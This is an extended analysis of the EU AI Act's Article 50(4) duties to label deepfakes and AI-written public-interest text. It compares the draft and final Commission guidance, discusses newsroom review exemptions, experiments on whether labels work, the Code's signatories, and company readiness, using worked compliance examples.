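The European Commission (2026) published a draft for consultation in May. The final text is more detailed and, on several points, more lenient toward people who make deepfakes.

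| Question | May draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Which invented subjects count? | Those that can exist or could have existed | Those that can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed |
| Whose reactions matter? | The people who may be exposed to the content | The reasonably foreseeable audience, taking its expectations into account |
| Must a private person label a political deepfake posted publicly? | Yes | No |
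| When is a work too commercial or informative for the lighter artistic rule? | When that is its primary purpose | When that is its exclusive nature |
| Can a missing label make content illegal under the Digital Services Act? | Possibly | Not addressed |

The Commission limited the change to the artistic rule by adding that when a deepfake is both informative and creative, it is always treated as informative and needs the full label. FESI, which represents the sporting goods industry, welcomed the greater attention to context but complained that the treatment of marketing was still uncertain and that the sector had not received the specific guidance it requested.

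### Four examples

If the bakery chain advertises its bread with a video of a baker who doesn't exist, the advert needs a full label, because she looks real, bakers exist, and viewers could believe that a real one is recommending the bread. An advert with a talking baguette would need no label, because no one would take it for a recording. If the chain commissioned the advert and left all decisions about AI to an agency, the agency would be the deployer, a point Mishcon de Reya singles out for advertisers.

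A newspaper must also label audio in which cloned voices of its podcast presenters discuss the news, even if the presenters consented and the script is accurate, because listeners would still believe that the presenters had recorded the conversation. But the newspaper can use AI to remove background noise from a real recording without labelling it. A publisher can also use cloned voices for the characters in an audiobook, as long as it doesn't deceive listeners about who the narrators are.

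A comedy programme's realistic video of a minister auctioning hospital beds is a deepfake, but the lighter rule for satire applies if the audience will evidently recognise it as a joke. If the video instead shows the minister announcing a plausible cut to hospital funding, viewers might mistake it for news, so it needs a full label. An ordinary cartoon of the minister would not be a deepfake.

The fourth case is a cake photograph that the bakery chain has retouched with AI. Correcting the colours or replacing a dull background does not normally create a deepfake. Adding a third layer and doubling the cherries does, because customers would expect a different cake from the one they get. Many real edits fall between these examples. The Commission allows "cosmetic adjustments" but counts a picture that makes a product look more appealing than it is as a deepfake if it can mislead. Article 50(4)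 covers only AI, so a designer who painted in the extra cherries by hand would not have to label the picture, although consumer law could prohibit both the AI and hand-painted versions as misleading.

### How to label under the Transparency Code

The second part of the European Commission's Transparency Code sets out how signatories label deepfakes. The main element of the label is "AI" in capital letters, unless a country's language law requires another abbreviation. Deployers can design their own label or use one of three free EU icons, which read "AI generated", "AI modified" or, in the basic version, just "AI". The size, colour and typeface can vary as long as people can read and recognise the label.

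The label on an image might go in the top right corner, where no other element covers it. People must be able to recognise it immediately, without clicking or looking closely. The deployer should embed the label in the image or use an equivalent, such as an overlay that appears to be part of the image.

A video needs the label at the beginning, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after every interruption. Repeating the label helps people who join a live broadcast late and makes it more likely that a clip or screenshot will include it. The Code encourages deployers to keep the label visible throughout the deepfake.

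An audio deepfake starts with a short spoken notice in plain language. Where reminders are appropriate, a 40-minute podcast with two advertising breaks would need at least three notices, one at the start and one after each break. If the podcast plays on a phone or in a car with a screen, the deployer must also show the visual label. Signatories can use a distinctive sound instead of speech only if they teach the public what it means.

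The Code allows the spoken notice to be in English even if the recording is in another language. This is convenient for international publishers but fits poorly with the rule that the foreseeable audience must understand the notice, because people listening to a recording in Estonian, for example, may not speak English.

Signatories must also document how they apply labels, and must train or inform the staff involved. If someone sends a well-supported report that a label is missing or wrong, the signatory must review it and correct any breach without undue delay.

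### The lighter rule for art and satire

Deployers must still disclose a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Online, the label can appear beside the video instead of on it. A gallery can put the notice in its exhibition leaflet, and a cinema can print it on the ticket.

A film in which real actors perform in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, because audiences expect artificial scenery. But if AI is used to make a living actor look younger or to recreate a dead one, the film contains a deepfake and needs the lighter disclosure.

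The Code mentions end credits as a possible place for that disclosure, but it also requires the disclosure no later than when viewers first see the deepfake. A notice that appears only after the film would come too late. In May, the Commission said that end credits were not enough, but it left this out of the final Guidelines. A studio would be safer putting the notice in the opening credits or on the page where viewers start the film.

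The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, because the lighter rule increases the risk of deception. It considers the style of the work, where it appears and what the audience expects. A video of a non-existent influencer testing a sponsored product does not qualify if it only demonstrates the product. Nor does a realistic AI-generated video of the Holocaust shared on social media. A work that qualifies must still respect the rights of the people it depicts.

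### Personal use

The Commission now applies the exclusion for purely personal, non-professional use to deepfakes that people share on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who regularly earns money from their videos is acting professionally and must label them. If a volunteer makes a deepfake on behalf of a political party that is a deployer, the party must label it.

The Commission's May draft was stricter. It gave the example of someone who makes a deepfake of the local mayor to criticise a policy and posts it publicly. That person would have had to label the deepfake, because the Commission did not consider a public contribution to political debate purely personal. Under the final text, the same person does not have to label it.

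The final rule is simpler and spares authorities from policing millions of private accounts. But it leaves out some of the content most likely to mislead voters, since a convincing fake can spread just as far from a private account as from a company's. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, told Soares that the exclusion could be an easy defence. He cited a German case in which three people faced charges for republishing videos from the sanctioned broadcaster Russia Today. The court rejected the argument that they were not "operators" because they were unpaid, but McNamee thinks the case shows how vulnerable such a test is.

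The courts could also return to something like the May draft. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a data protection case, the Court of Justice held that publishing information on the open internet was not a purely personal or household activity. The AI Act uses similar words, and the Commission's Guidelines do not bind the Court. But the Act has a different purpose, and a court might hesitate to fine someone who relied on the Commission's example.

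### Platforms

Platforms that only host deepfakes are not deployers, but a platform that makes an AI-generated video to advertise itself is the deployer for that video.

Many platforms have a switch that lets people declare AI content when they upload it. A deployer can rely on that switch if it produces a clear label, but has to label the content separately anywhere else it posts it, such as its own website. Greenberg Traurig warned, based on the draft, that a platform's automatic labels do not relieve the deployer of its duty. This is sensible, because the deployer can't be sure that the platform's software will recognise every deepfake.

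The Digital Services Act can fill part of the gap. It requires the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to reduce the serious risks their services create. The measures it lists include prominent labels on deceptive images, audio and video. These labels can cover fakes made without AI, as well as fakes from private individuals who have no duty to label them. But a platform can argue that other measures reduce the risk well enough.

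### Satire out of context and makers who will not label

McNamee also objects that a satirical video may be an obvious joke on a comedy programme's page, but "the 'obviousness' disappears" when someone reposts it elsewhere. The lighter rule makes this worse, because a label beside the video is lost when someone copies only the video.

The Commission judges a deepfake by the audience its maker could reasonably foresee. It also strongly encourages platforms to preserve labels, and the Code encourages makers to work with distributors so that the label stays with the content. This is fair to the comedy programme, which can't control every copy, but it doesn't help much with copies that have no label. Someone who reposts the video of the minister did not use the AI, so they are not a deployer, and nobody has a duty under Article 50(4) to add the missing label. The programme could avoid the problem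 by embedding a small label in the picture, as it would for any other video.

A more basic objection is that people who want to deceive will not label their deepfakes. Fraudsters who clone a chief executive's voice to order a bank transfer are unlikely to disclose that the voice is fake. Propagandists outside the EU who post deepfakes on the open internet also fall under the duty, but the threat of a European fine will rarely deter them.

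Article 50(4) therefore mostly affects people who are willing to follow it. Other laws have to deal with the rest, and a deepfake that breaks them is still unlawful if it is labelled. The Commission points to criminal law on child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and to the rules on misleading advertising. People depicted in a deepfake may also be able to use data protection law and their rights over their own image and voice.

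The Commission's May draft said that an unmarked deepfake might count as illegal content under the Digital Services Act simply because it broke Article 50. The public could then also have reported such deepfakes to platforms as illegal content. The Commission left this out of the final text. People can still make the argument, since the Digital Services Act defines illegal content broadly enough to include any breach of EU law, but platforms have less reason to accept it.

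Critics also argue that even a correct label does not address the main harm. McNamee thinks the greater danger is often an image's effect as propaganda, which can persist after people learn it is fake. The Code's drafters partly agree, describing the label as information about where content came from, not whether to trust it. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) similarly argues that the new rules can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves address the broader threats to European democracies.

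### What experiments show about visible labels

People seem to notice clear labels. The Commission tested several icon designs in several member states before it chose the EU icons. All were easy to notice, but those with an explanatory word such as "modified" did significantly better than the letters alone. The Code still allows the basic icon without any words. The Code summarises the test without giving figures, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

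In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 911 people to see social media posts with one of ten label designs or none. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content. They did not significantly change whether people expected to like, share or comment on it.

Labels can also weaken belief in a false claim. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans across two experiments. Some labels explained how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claim, but those that only disclosed the use of AI, as the EU label does, had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. Platforms therefore have less reason to fear that such labels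 will reduce engagement, although what people say in a survey may differ from what they do online.

Video may be harder to discount. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, using a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most participants relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that it was fake. This included people who said they believed the warning. A confession is unusually powerful evidence, so a deepfake advert or political speech might have less effect. But the warning was also more explicit than the letters "AI" in a corner of the screen, so a label like that might work less well.

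In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU to judge claims that came with images. Labels on AI-generated images made false claims less credible, as intended, but made true claims less credible too. When labels were in use, people also found false claims with unlabelled, human-made images more credible.

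This last effect is partly a reasonable inference. Suppose 40 of the 100 realistic videos in a social media feed are deepfakes. Without labels, each video has a 40% chance of being fake. If the makers of 30 deepfakes label them, only 10 of the 70 unlabelled videos are fake. The chance that an unlabelled video is fake falls to about 14%, so viewers have good reason to trust it more. They will then also be more likely to trust the 10 unlabelled deepfakes, which probably come from the people most determined to deceive.

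More complete labelling would reduce the number of fakes that benefit from having no label, but the exclusion of personal use makes this harder. Public information about the icon could also help if it included a warning that unlabelled content may still be fake. None of these four studies tested the EU icon, and a label might work better once people are familiar with it or become easier to ignore.

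### Early practice and enforcement

*Missing the Mark*, the 2025 audit of 50 image generators, found adequate deepfake labelling in only 18% of them, less than half the share with adequate machine-readable marking. A business using one of the other generators would have had to add the label itself. Since August, businesses have been able to use the free EU icons for this. There is no comparable public count of how many adverts, podcasts or videos now carry a label.

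By early December 2026, no authority had publicly announced a fine or formal case over an unlabelled deepfake. Most such cases would fall to national authorities, because most deployers are ordinary businesses that use someone else's AI. An unlabelled deepfake is harder to find than a chatbot without a notice. An inspector can check a chatbot by opening it, but with a deepfake, the inspector must first suspect that a convincing video is fake and then show that the company used AI to make it. The provider's invisible mark could supply that evidence if it is still in the file.

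## AI-written text on matters of public interest and the news media

Under the second duty in Article 50(4), a deployer that publishes AI-written or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used, even if the text is entirely accurate. Unlike a deepfake, the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Professional newsrooms are supposed to meet both conditions anyway, so the duty's effect on the news depends mostly on how strictly authorities interpret the exemption.

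### Which texts the duty covers

The European Commission's Transparency Guidelines treat text as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay, so an article behind a paywall counts. This excludes business correspondence, text on a company's internal network or in a small closed chat group, and a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

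Text informs the public if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so the duty covers comment pieces as well as news reports. A matter is of public interest if it is relevant to society, even if only locally, and merits public debate or scrutiny. Politics, public services, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety qualify, as do economic, scientific and cultural developments that people may reasonably debate.

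The Commission's examples of text covered by the duty extend well beyond newspapers, to a lifestyle website's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease, a listed company's reports to investors, and a weather service's storm warning on social media. Fantasy novels and a consultant's advice to a client fall outside the duty. So do advertising and product descriptions, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

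None of the examples is a press release, but the same criteria apply. An AI-written release about the bakery chain's new almond croissant is advertising and needs no label. A release about a bread recall concerns consumer safety, so the duty applies once the chain puts it on its website. The duty probably also applies to a release about closing a factory that employs 400 people in a small town, because residents will debate the closure. If the chain only emails a release to a dozen reporters, it has not published it.

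An AI-written council notice about new bin collection days is covered because it concerns public services, even though few people would call it news. The council can usually omit the label if a responsible official checks the notice. Police can publish an AI-written warning without a review or a label if the law authorises that use of AI to prevent or investigate crime.

Sports results are harder to classify. A routine score conveys a fact but hardly merits public debate, so an automated results page is probably outside the duty. A report on doping or on a city's spending on a stadium is covered. Ordinary match reports fall somewhere in between, and a site that publishes thousands of them might find it easier to label them all than to decide case by case.

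Under the Transparency Code, the label goes above the text, near the headline or in the publication details at the beginning. Deployers can use the same "AI" icon as for deepfakes and, where appropriate, label only the part that AI wrote or changed. A note at the end of an article comes too late, because readers must be told when they first see the text.

### What the exception requires

The first of the exception's two conditions is human review or editorial control. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power. The Commission expects fact-checking in both cases.

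Spell-checking does not count as review, because a language model can invent a quotation or put a councillor in the wrong party in grammatically correct prose. Automated checks do not count either, because no person has judged the content. The Commission's example of insufficient review is an article that one AI system writes and another edits, and that a human editor then checks only superficially for grammar. Neither having an editorial policy nor quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the substance counts as review.

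These details come from the Commission. The Act itself requires only "a process of human review or editorial control", so a publisher could argue in court that the Commission demands more than the Act does. But without some minimum standard, a deployer could avoid the disclosure duty by having someone approve text without reading it.

The second condition is that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, which the Commission understands as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission also wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. An established newspaper probably meets this condition already, but an anonymous website may not, even if its owner reads every article.

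The distinction also matters to companies outside the media. *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that after human review, responsibility often remains internal, as part of a company's compliance work. A compliance officer can review an AI-written sustainability report, but the company must also ensure that someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

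The review must cover the version that readers see. If AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exception no longer applies, because nobody has approved the new content. Correcting a comma is not a substantive change, but rewriting a headline to attract more readers might be, since a headline can change what an article claims. The publisher should be able to regain the exception by having an editor check the new version.

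Editorial review exempts only text from the labelling requirement. A deepfake needs a label even after editorial review, according to *EU počela da primenjuje pravila o označavanju AI sadržaja*, a guide from ANEM, a Serbian media association. If an editor approves an AI-written article with a realistic AI-generated photograph of a council meeting, only the photograph needs a label.

### Three newsroom cases

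If a financial news site publishes an AI-written report on the day's share prices without anyone reading it first, the report needs a label because it covers economic developments that people may debate. The label is still required if an editor approved the AI's instructions months earlier, or if software compares each figure with the stock exchange's data. If an editor properly checks every tenth report, only those reports are exempt. The duty probably does not cover an older program that only inserts numbers into fixed sentences, because such a program is unlikely to count as an AI system.

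The site may have another reason not to publish the report unread. The European Media Freedom Act, an EU law from 2024, gives media outlets some protection when the largest platforms want to restrict their content. To qualify, an outlet must declare, among other things, that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. Labelling the unread report would satisfy the AI Act, but publishing it would still contradict that declaration.

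In the second case, a local reporter uses AI to turn her notes from a council meeting into a 600-word draft. An editor compares the figures with the council's papers, checks a quotation against the recording, removes an unsupported claim and approves the article. The article needs no label, even if AI wrote most of the sentences, because the editor has reviewed it and the newspaper is legally responsible for it. If the website's software then adds an AI-generated summary at the top, the newspaper must either have someone check the summary or label it. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision.

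The third case is a machine translation of a story that a reporter wrote in French. The Commission lists an AI-supported translation as exempt if a person has reviewed it, which implies that an unreviewed one needs a visible label. The translation does not need a machine-readable mark, however, because the Commission treats translation as a minor alteration.

A publisher could argue that translation should count as a minor alteration in both cases, but the disclosure rule for text has no exception for minor alterations. It is safer to have someone who reads both languages check the translation. An editor who knows only German could notice an implausible figure but might miss that the translation had dropped "not" from a minister's denial.

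### Text written before 2 August 2026

The cut-off for text is the date of publication. If a health website used AI to write 50 articles on vaccination in June and published 30 of them in July, it doesn't have to label those 30. It must label the other 20 if it publishes them on or after 2 August, unless they qualify for the exception. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, but the Commission encourages deployers to add one.

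The Guidelines do not explain how this works for articles that publishers keep updating. If AI substantially rewrites part of a July article in October, the publisher should probably treat the changed part as newly published text.

### Records of editorial review

Publishers objected more to having to prove that they had reviewed AI-written text than to reviewing it. The final version of the Transparency Code has much lighter requirements for this proof than the first draft did.

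| Version | What a deployer would need in order to rely on the exception |
|---|---|
| First draft, December 2025 | The name of the person with editorial responsibility, the review measures, the date of approval and a reference to the approved version |
| Second draft, March 2026 | "Minimal documentation", including the name of whoever holds editorial responsibility and an overview of the review measures and staff |
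| Final text, June 2026 | For media outlets that already follow editorial standards, their existing procedures; for others, a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the review measures and staff |

Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) described the records in the first draft as "specific logs identifying the human reviewer and date of approval". According to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*, a deployer without these records would have had to disclose its use of AI under that draft.

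In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists called this an unacceptable formalisation of editorial work. They argued that it would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions, conflict with the constitutional protection of the press in both countries, and undermine the exemptions for journalism in data protection law. A government that wanted to put pressure on a newspaper could use a record of who approved an article about a minister, and when.

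In the second draft, the European Commission (2026) removed the approval date and the reference to the final version from the list, and let media outlets rely on their existing processes. Under Commitment 4 of the final Code, deployers do not have to document every review of a text, and the commitment must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources.

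The final Guidelines left out one of the unions' proposals, that authorities presume editorial control at outlets that meet the requirement of legal responsibility. An outlet can rely on its existing processes and professional standards, but it must actually use them. An established newspaper that published unlabelled AI articles without anyone reading them would therefore breach the duty.

Other signatories, such as a university or the bakery chain, need a written policy proportionate to their size and resources, and must publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, expects trade publications and companies with their own newsrooms to have to choose between labelling their AI-written material and setting up a properly qualified editorial process. A company that publishes 100 AI-written market commentaries a day would need 25 hours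 of staff time a day to review each one for 15 minutes, while adding a label would take almost no time.

The Code doesn't require records of individual reviews, but they could help a publisher answer a complaint. Labrador CMS, which sells publishing software to newsrooms, offers to log journalists' edits to AI drafts as evidence for the exception. Such a log is imperfect evidence, because an editor can check every fact without changing the text, or rewrite much of it without checking anything.

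An authority would have similar trouble proving a breach. A text watermark might show that AI wrote much of an article, but not whether an editor checked it. To find out, the authority would have to question the newsroom about its work, which is the kind of interference the unions fear.

### What broadcasters, journalists and governments wanted

Broadcasters argued that people would ignore labels if there were too many. In *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, announced a joint letter with private broadcasters and advertising sales houses. EBU lawyer Sophia Wistehube warned that labels would "lose their meaning exactly where it matters most". The letter was mainly about deepfakes, but the broadcasters also asked the Commission to take account of their strict editorial standards and human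 editorial responsibility.

On deepfakes, the final Guidelines moved partly towards the broadcasters' position by giving more weight to what the audience expects. For text, the Guidelines allow media companies to rely on their editorial processes. That provision can't be attributed entirely to the letter, because the March draft of the Code had already included a similar rule.

The European Federation of Journalists, in *EFJ publishes its position on Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*, wants both labels on AI-generated content and a ban on AI producing content without human review. The Act is less strict and lets publishers choose between labelling the text and reviewing it. The Commission's demanding definition of review gives the federation part of what it wants, but readers of a reviewed article still have no right to know that AI wrote it.

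In *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland*, the German federal government told the media that journalistic articles need no label if they are adequately checked before publication and a newsroom takes responsibility for them. A text from the Landtag Niedersachsen, the state parliament of Lower Saxony, calls for consistent monitoring and effective enforcement of the labelling duties in journalism. It describes this exception as requiring both human review and editorial control, although the Act requires only one of them.

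### How much published news AI writes

The best evidence on how much news could go unlabelled comes from the United States. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell and colleagues used the AI detector Pangram to check about 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. The detector classified about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at smaller local papers and in subjects such as weather and technology.

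The researchers also examined 45,000 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, which were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as news articles from the same papers. Outside contributors write many opinion pieces, so an editor may not know that AI was used. Under the EU rule, this would not matter if the piece were carefully edited.

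Only five of the 100 flagged articles the researchers read disclosed the use of AI. The figures may not hold for Europe, and a detector cannot show whether an editor reviewed a text. But the figures support the criticism that most AI-assisted news could remain unlabelled. If a European paper published 200 articles a day and used AI at the same rate, about 18 would contain AI-generated text. If editors properly reviewed 17 of them, only one would need a label.

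Defenders of the exception can reply that readers mainly need to know whether someone has checked the article and will take responsibility for any mistakes. This argument is reasonable for a report on a council budget but less convincing for a personal column, whose readers may care whether the columnist formed the opinions and chose the words.

*AI transparency in European news media* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026) sets out a study of how European news organisations interpret the Article 50 rule on AI-written text, what they tell their audiences and what editorial safeguards they describe. Comparing these descriptions with editors' daily work would be harder, but it would show whether editors actually carry out the review that justifies leaving out a label.

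### What labels do to trust and persuasion

Publishers have some reason to fear that AI labels reduce trust. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

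The experiments also suggested that this happened because people assumed AI had written the labelled content entirely by itself, without human supervision. This supports the exception, because a label on a carefully edited article could mislead readers. The assumption about supervision will more often be correct where the Act does require a label.

In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2025), Toff and Simon showed Americans real AI-generated news articles. People trusted the articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even though they didn't judge them less accurate or less fair. Trust fell mainly among people who trusted the news more to begin with, who are often a newspaper's most valuable readers. Listing an article's sources largely removed the effect, so publishers that have to use a label could list their sources to limit the loss of trust.

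Labels seem to do much less to protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they found the message or whether they intended to share it.

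The British experiment with campaign chatbots also found that an AI label alone did not make the chatbots less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, which may have made the message more credible than a plain "AI" icon would. Most people also don't hold strong views on the policy questions they used. Even so, there is little reason to expect a label on an AI-written editorial to make its argument less convincing.

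Publishers can avoid the label by having someone check the text, so their fear of losing trust may help readers more than the label does. This incentive is weakest for sites that care little about their reputation and publish large amounts of AI text cheaply. They have the most reason to skip the review, and may also omit the label if they don't expect anyone to investigate.

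## How ready companies and national authorities were

Large AI developers and newspapers have lawyers who follow EU rules closely. Article 50 also applies to bakery chains, town councils and hotels that use AI-generated people in adverts, and there is much less evidence of how well these organisations prepared.

### Who signed the Transparency Code

On 31 July 2026, the European Commission announced that more than 180 organisations had signed the Transparency Code, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). By 18 November, the Commission listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1, on marking by providers, and 219 Section 2, on labelling by deployers, so 56 had signed both.

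Most of the best-known chatbot makers signed Section 1, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. So did Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars. Meta signed too, although it had refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code. The list does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, TikTok, the image generator Midjourney or the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs.

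A company can mark its content well without signing the Code. Adobe, for example, helped found the coalition behind C2PA. But the Code's coverage has a gap without Midjourney and ElevenLabs, whose products can make realistic pictures and voices.

The signatories of Section 2 are more varied and include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the jeweller Bulgari, the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania. Local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, account for 14 of the 219 entries, so the number of independent organisations is somewhat lower. Several Lithuanian and Greek news sites signed, but no public broadcaster did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft signed only Section 1. They must still label any deepfakes they publish in their own advertising, but they have not promised to follow the Code's method.

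The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that a senior executive must sign and that the company must commit to a whole section of the code. The company signs by filling in a form and emailing it, and the procedure includes no test of its marks or labels. Anthropic, for example, signed although its description of its marking mentions no watermark in images.

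The total is also a poor measure of how many companies with duties were ready. Developers of AI models and sellers of marking tools can sign Section 1 even if they have no marking duty. And 266 organisations are a tiny share of those in Europe that publish AI-generated content.

### What the readiness surveys measured

Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm in Zagreb, reported in a press release on 1 April that 78% of the clients it had assessed had not taken "meaningful steps" towards compliance with the AI Act. The clients were in eight industries, including finance, healthcare and retail. The figure is widely repeated as the share of enterprises that were unprepared for the Act, but the press release doesn't give the number of clients, the questions or a definition of a meaningful step.

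The figure's reliability is hard to judge without a sample size. If Vision Compliance had assessed 50 randomly chosen companies, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. With 1,000, it would be less than 3. But a firm's clients are not a random sample. Companies that hire a compliance adviser may take the law more seriously than most, or they may have hired one because they were behind. The firm also sells compliance help, so it may benefit from a finding that companies are unprepared.

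It also found that 83% of the organisations had no formal inventory of their AI systems, 74% had nobody in charge of AI compliance, and 61% had no process for producing the technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. The Act does not generally require companies to keep an inventory or appoint someone to manage compliance, although both are useful. The AI Omnibus has since postponed the documentation requirement to December 2027 or later. None of the figures concerns chatbot notices, machine-readable marks or deepfake labels.

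Mills (2026) repeated the 78% figure in *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026*. The article's summary wrongly states that full enforcement for high-risk systems began in August, though Mills gives the correct, later dates further down. The summary also states that 78% "remain unprepared", although the figure was almost five months old by August.

Mills cites two other studies, which also reveal little about Article 50. One, by the data security company Kiteworks, found that most organisations could not trace where their training data came from and that a third had no audit logs. Mills connects these gaps to the requirements for high-risk systems. The other, by appliedAI, found that many companies' AI systems had unclear risk classifications, but it dates from early 2023, before legislators agreed on the Act.

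For *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026), the advisory firm Sprinkling Act screened 50 European AI companies in April and published its full methodology. The report assumed that the rules for high-risk uses would begin in August, which was still the law at the time. It covered only AI companies, so it can't show how ready their customers were.

An adviser writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes assessing about a dozen organisations that use AI. Their teams typically spent weeks debating whether they were providers or deployers and then went no further. A dozen cases can't show how common this is, and the article mainly concerns high-risk systems, but preparation for Article 50 could easily stall in the same way.

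The best evidence on Article 50 comes from researchers who tested products rather than asking companies about their plans. *Missing the Mark*, the 2025 audit, checked a known sample of image generators for the marks and labels the article requires and found that most lacked adequate ones. It covered only images and took place before the duties applied, so it shows how much work providers had left but not how many finished in time.

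### What a company that buys its AI has to do

Suppose the bakery chain has 600 employees, a turnover of €40 million and no AI developers. Its first task is to find out where it uses AI. Vision Compliance found that organisations already complying with the GDPR were better prepared, and the chain could start with the records it keeps under that law. It should also ask each department, because the marketing team may be paying for an image generator that the IT department doesn't know about.

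The inventory might contain six tools:

| Tool | What Article 50 requires of the chain |
|---|---|
| A chatbot on its website, under the supplier's name | Nothing, because the supplier must build in the notice |
| An image generator for adverts | Label any picture or video that counts as a deepfake |
| A language model for website text | Label text on matters of public interest, such as a bread recall, or have a person review it and take editorial responsibility |
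| Shop cameras that read customers' expressions and choose an advert | Tell customers that the system is operating |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Nothing, but high-risk rules apply from December 2027 |
| Software that predicts how much flour to order | Nothing |

The chain is the deployer of all six tools. If the chain had the chatbot built and named it "Bella", it would also have a provider's duties, so it should settle whether it will be a provider before the marketing team chooses a name.

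The cameras are the most urgent issue because they affect every customer who walks in. 高 gives a similar example, in which a shop whose cameras analyse customers' emotions must put up a prominent notice. The chain also needs to check whether data protection law allows the cameras at all.

For adverts and website text, the law firm Morgan Lewis advises deployers to decide in advance what triggers a disclosure, who is responsible for it and what form it takes. The chain could write this on a single page. The marketing manager would add the EU icon to a realistic AI-generated picture of a baker. The food safety manager would check the facts in an AI-generated text about allergies, and the chain would take legal responsibility for publishing it. A picture of a talking baguette could be printed without going to either manager.

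Morgan Lewis also recommends asking suppliers how they mark content and whether they were relying on the extra time until 2 December. That period has ended, so the chain should ask whether the marks are switched on and whether they survive when staff export a file. If a supplier fails to mark its image generator's output, the supplier, not the chain, is in breach. But the chain may want a contract that requires the supplier to report such a failure, because customers will see the chain's name on the advert.

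Finally, the chain should keep the inventory, its reasons for each decision, the suppliers' answers and copies of the notices, in case an authority asks how it complies. A short note explaining why the baguette needs no label would take a minute to write now and would be much easier than reconstructing the reasoning two years later, when the designer may have left.

Most of the cost is staff time. In an illustrative case, the inventory takes five working days, the questions to suppliers take two, and the notices and written rules take three. An hour of training for 40 employees adds another five days. At an assumed €400 a day, the 15 days would cost €6,000, before any legal advice. A company with 50 AI tools or an unclear role could spend many times as much. For comparison, the chain's maximum fine for a breach of Article 50 would be €1.2 million, or 3% of its turnover.

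The recruitment software will probably cost more than the other five tools combined once the high-risk rules apply. Companies that confuse those rules with Article 50 may therefore overestimate what Article 50 will cost them, or spend their 2026 budget on documents they don't need until the end of 2027.

### The complaint about late guidance

The bakery chain could have made its inventory in 2025, but some of the details it needed came much later. The Commission published the Transparency Code 53 days before the duties began and the Transparency Guidelines only 13 days before. Companies that wanted to be on the first list of signatories had until 27 July, a week after the Guidelines. The law firm Morais Leitão had given clients a deadline of 22 July, just two days after the Guidelines were published.

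The Commission replies that the Act sets the date, regardless of when the Code appeared. It also points out that providers of existing generative systems got extra time to mark their output and that companies did not have to label content they had already published. Defenders of the timetable can add that legislators settled the duties in 2024 and that a draft of the Code had been public since December 2025.

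Companies also knew that the final Code would come late. Liebermann's *European Commission Announces Work On Code Of Practice On Transparency* set out the schedule after drafting formally began on 5 November 2025: a first draft in December, a second around March and the final text in May or June. The Commission kept to that schedule, so the delay came from the original plan, which left companies at most three months with the final Code before August 2026.

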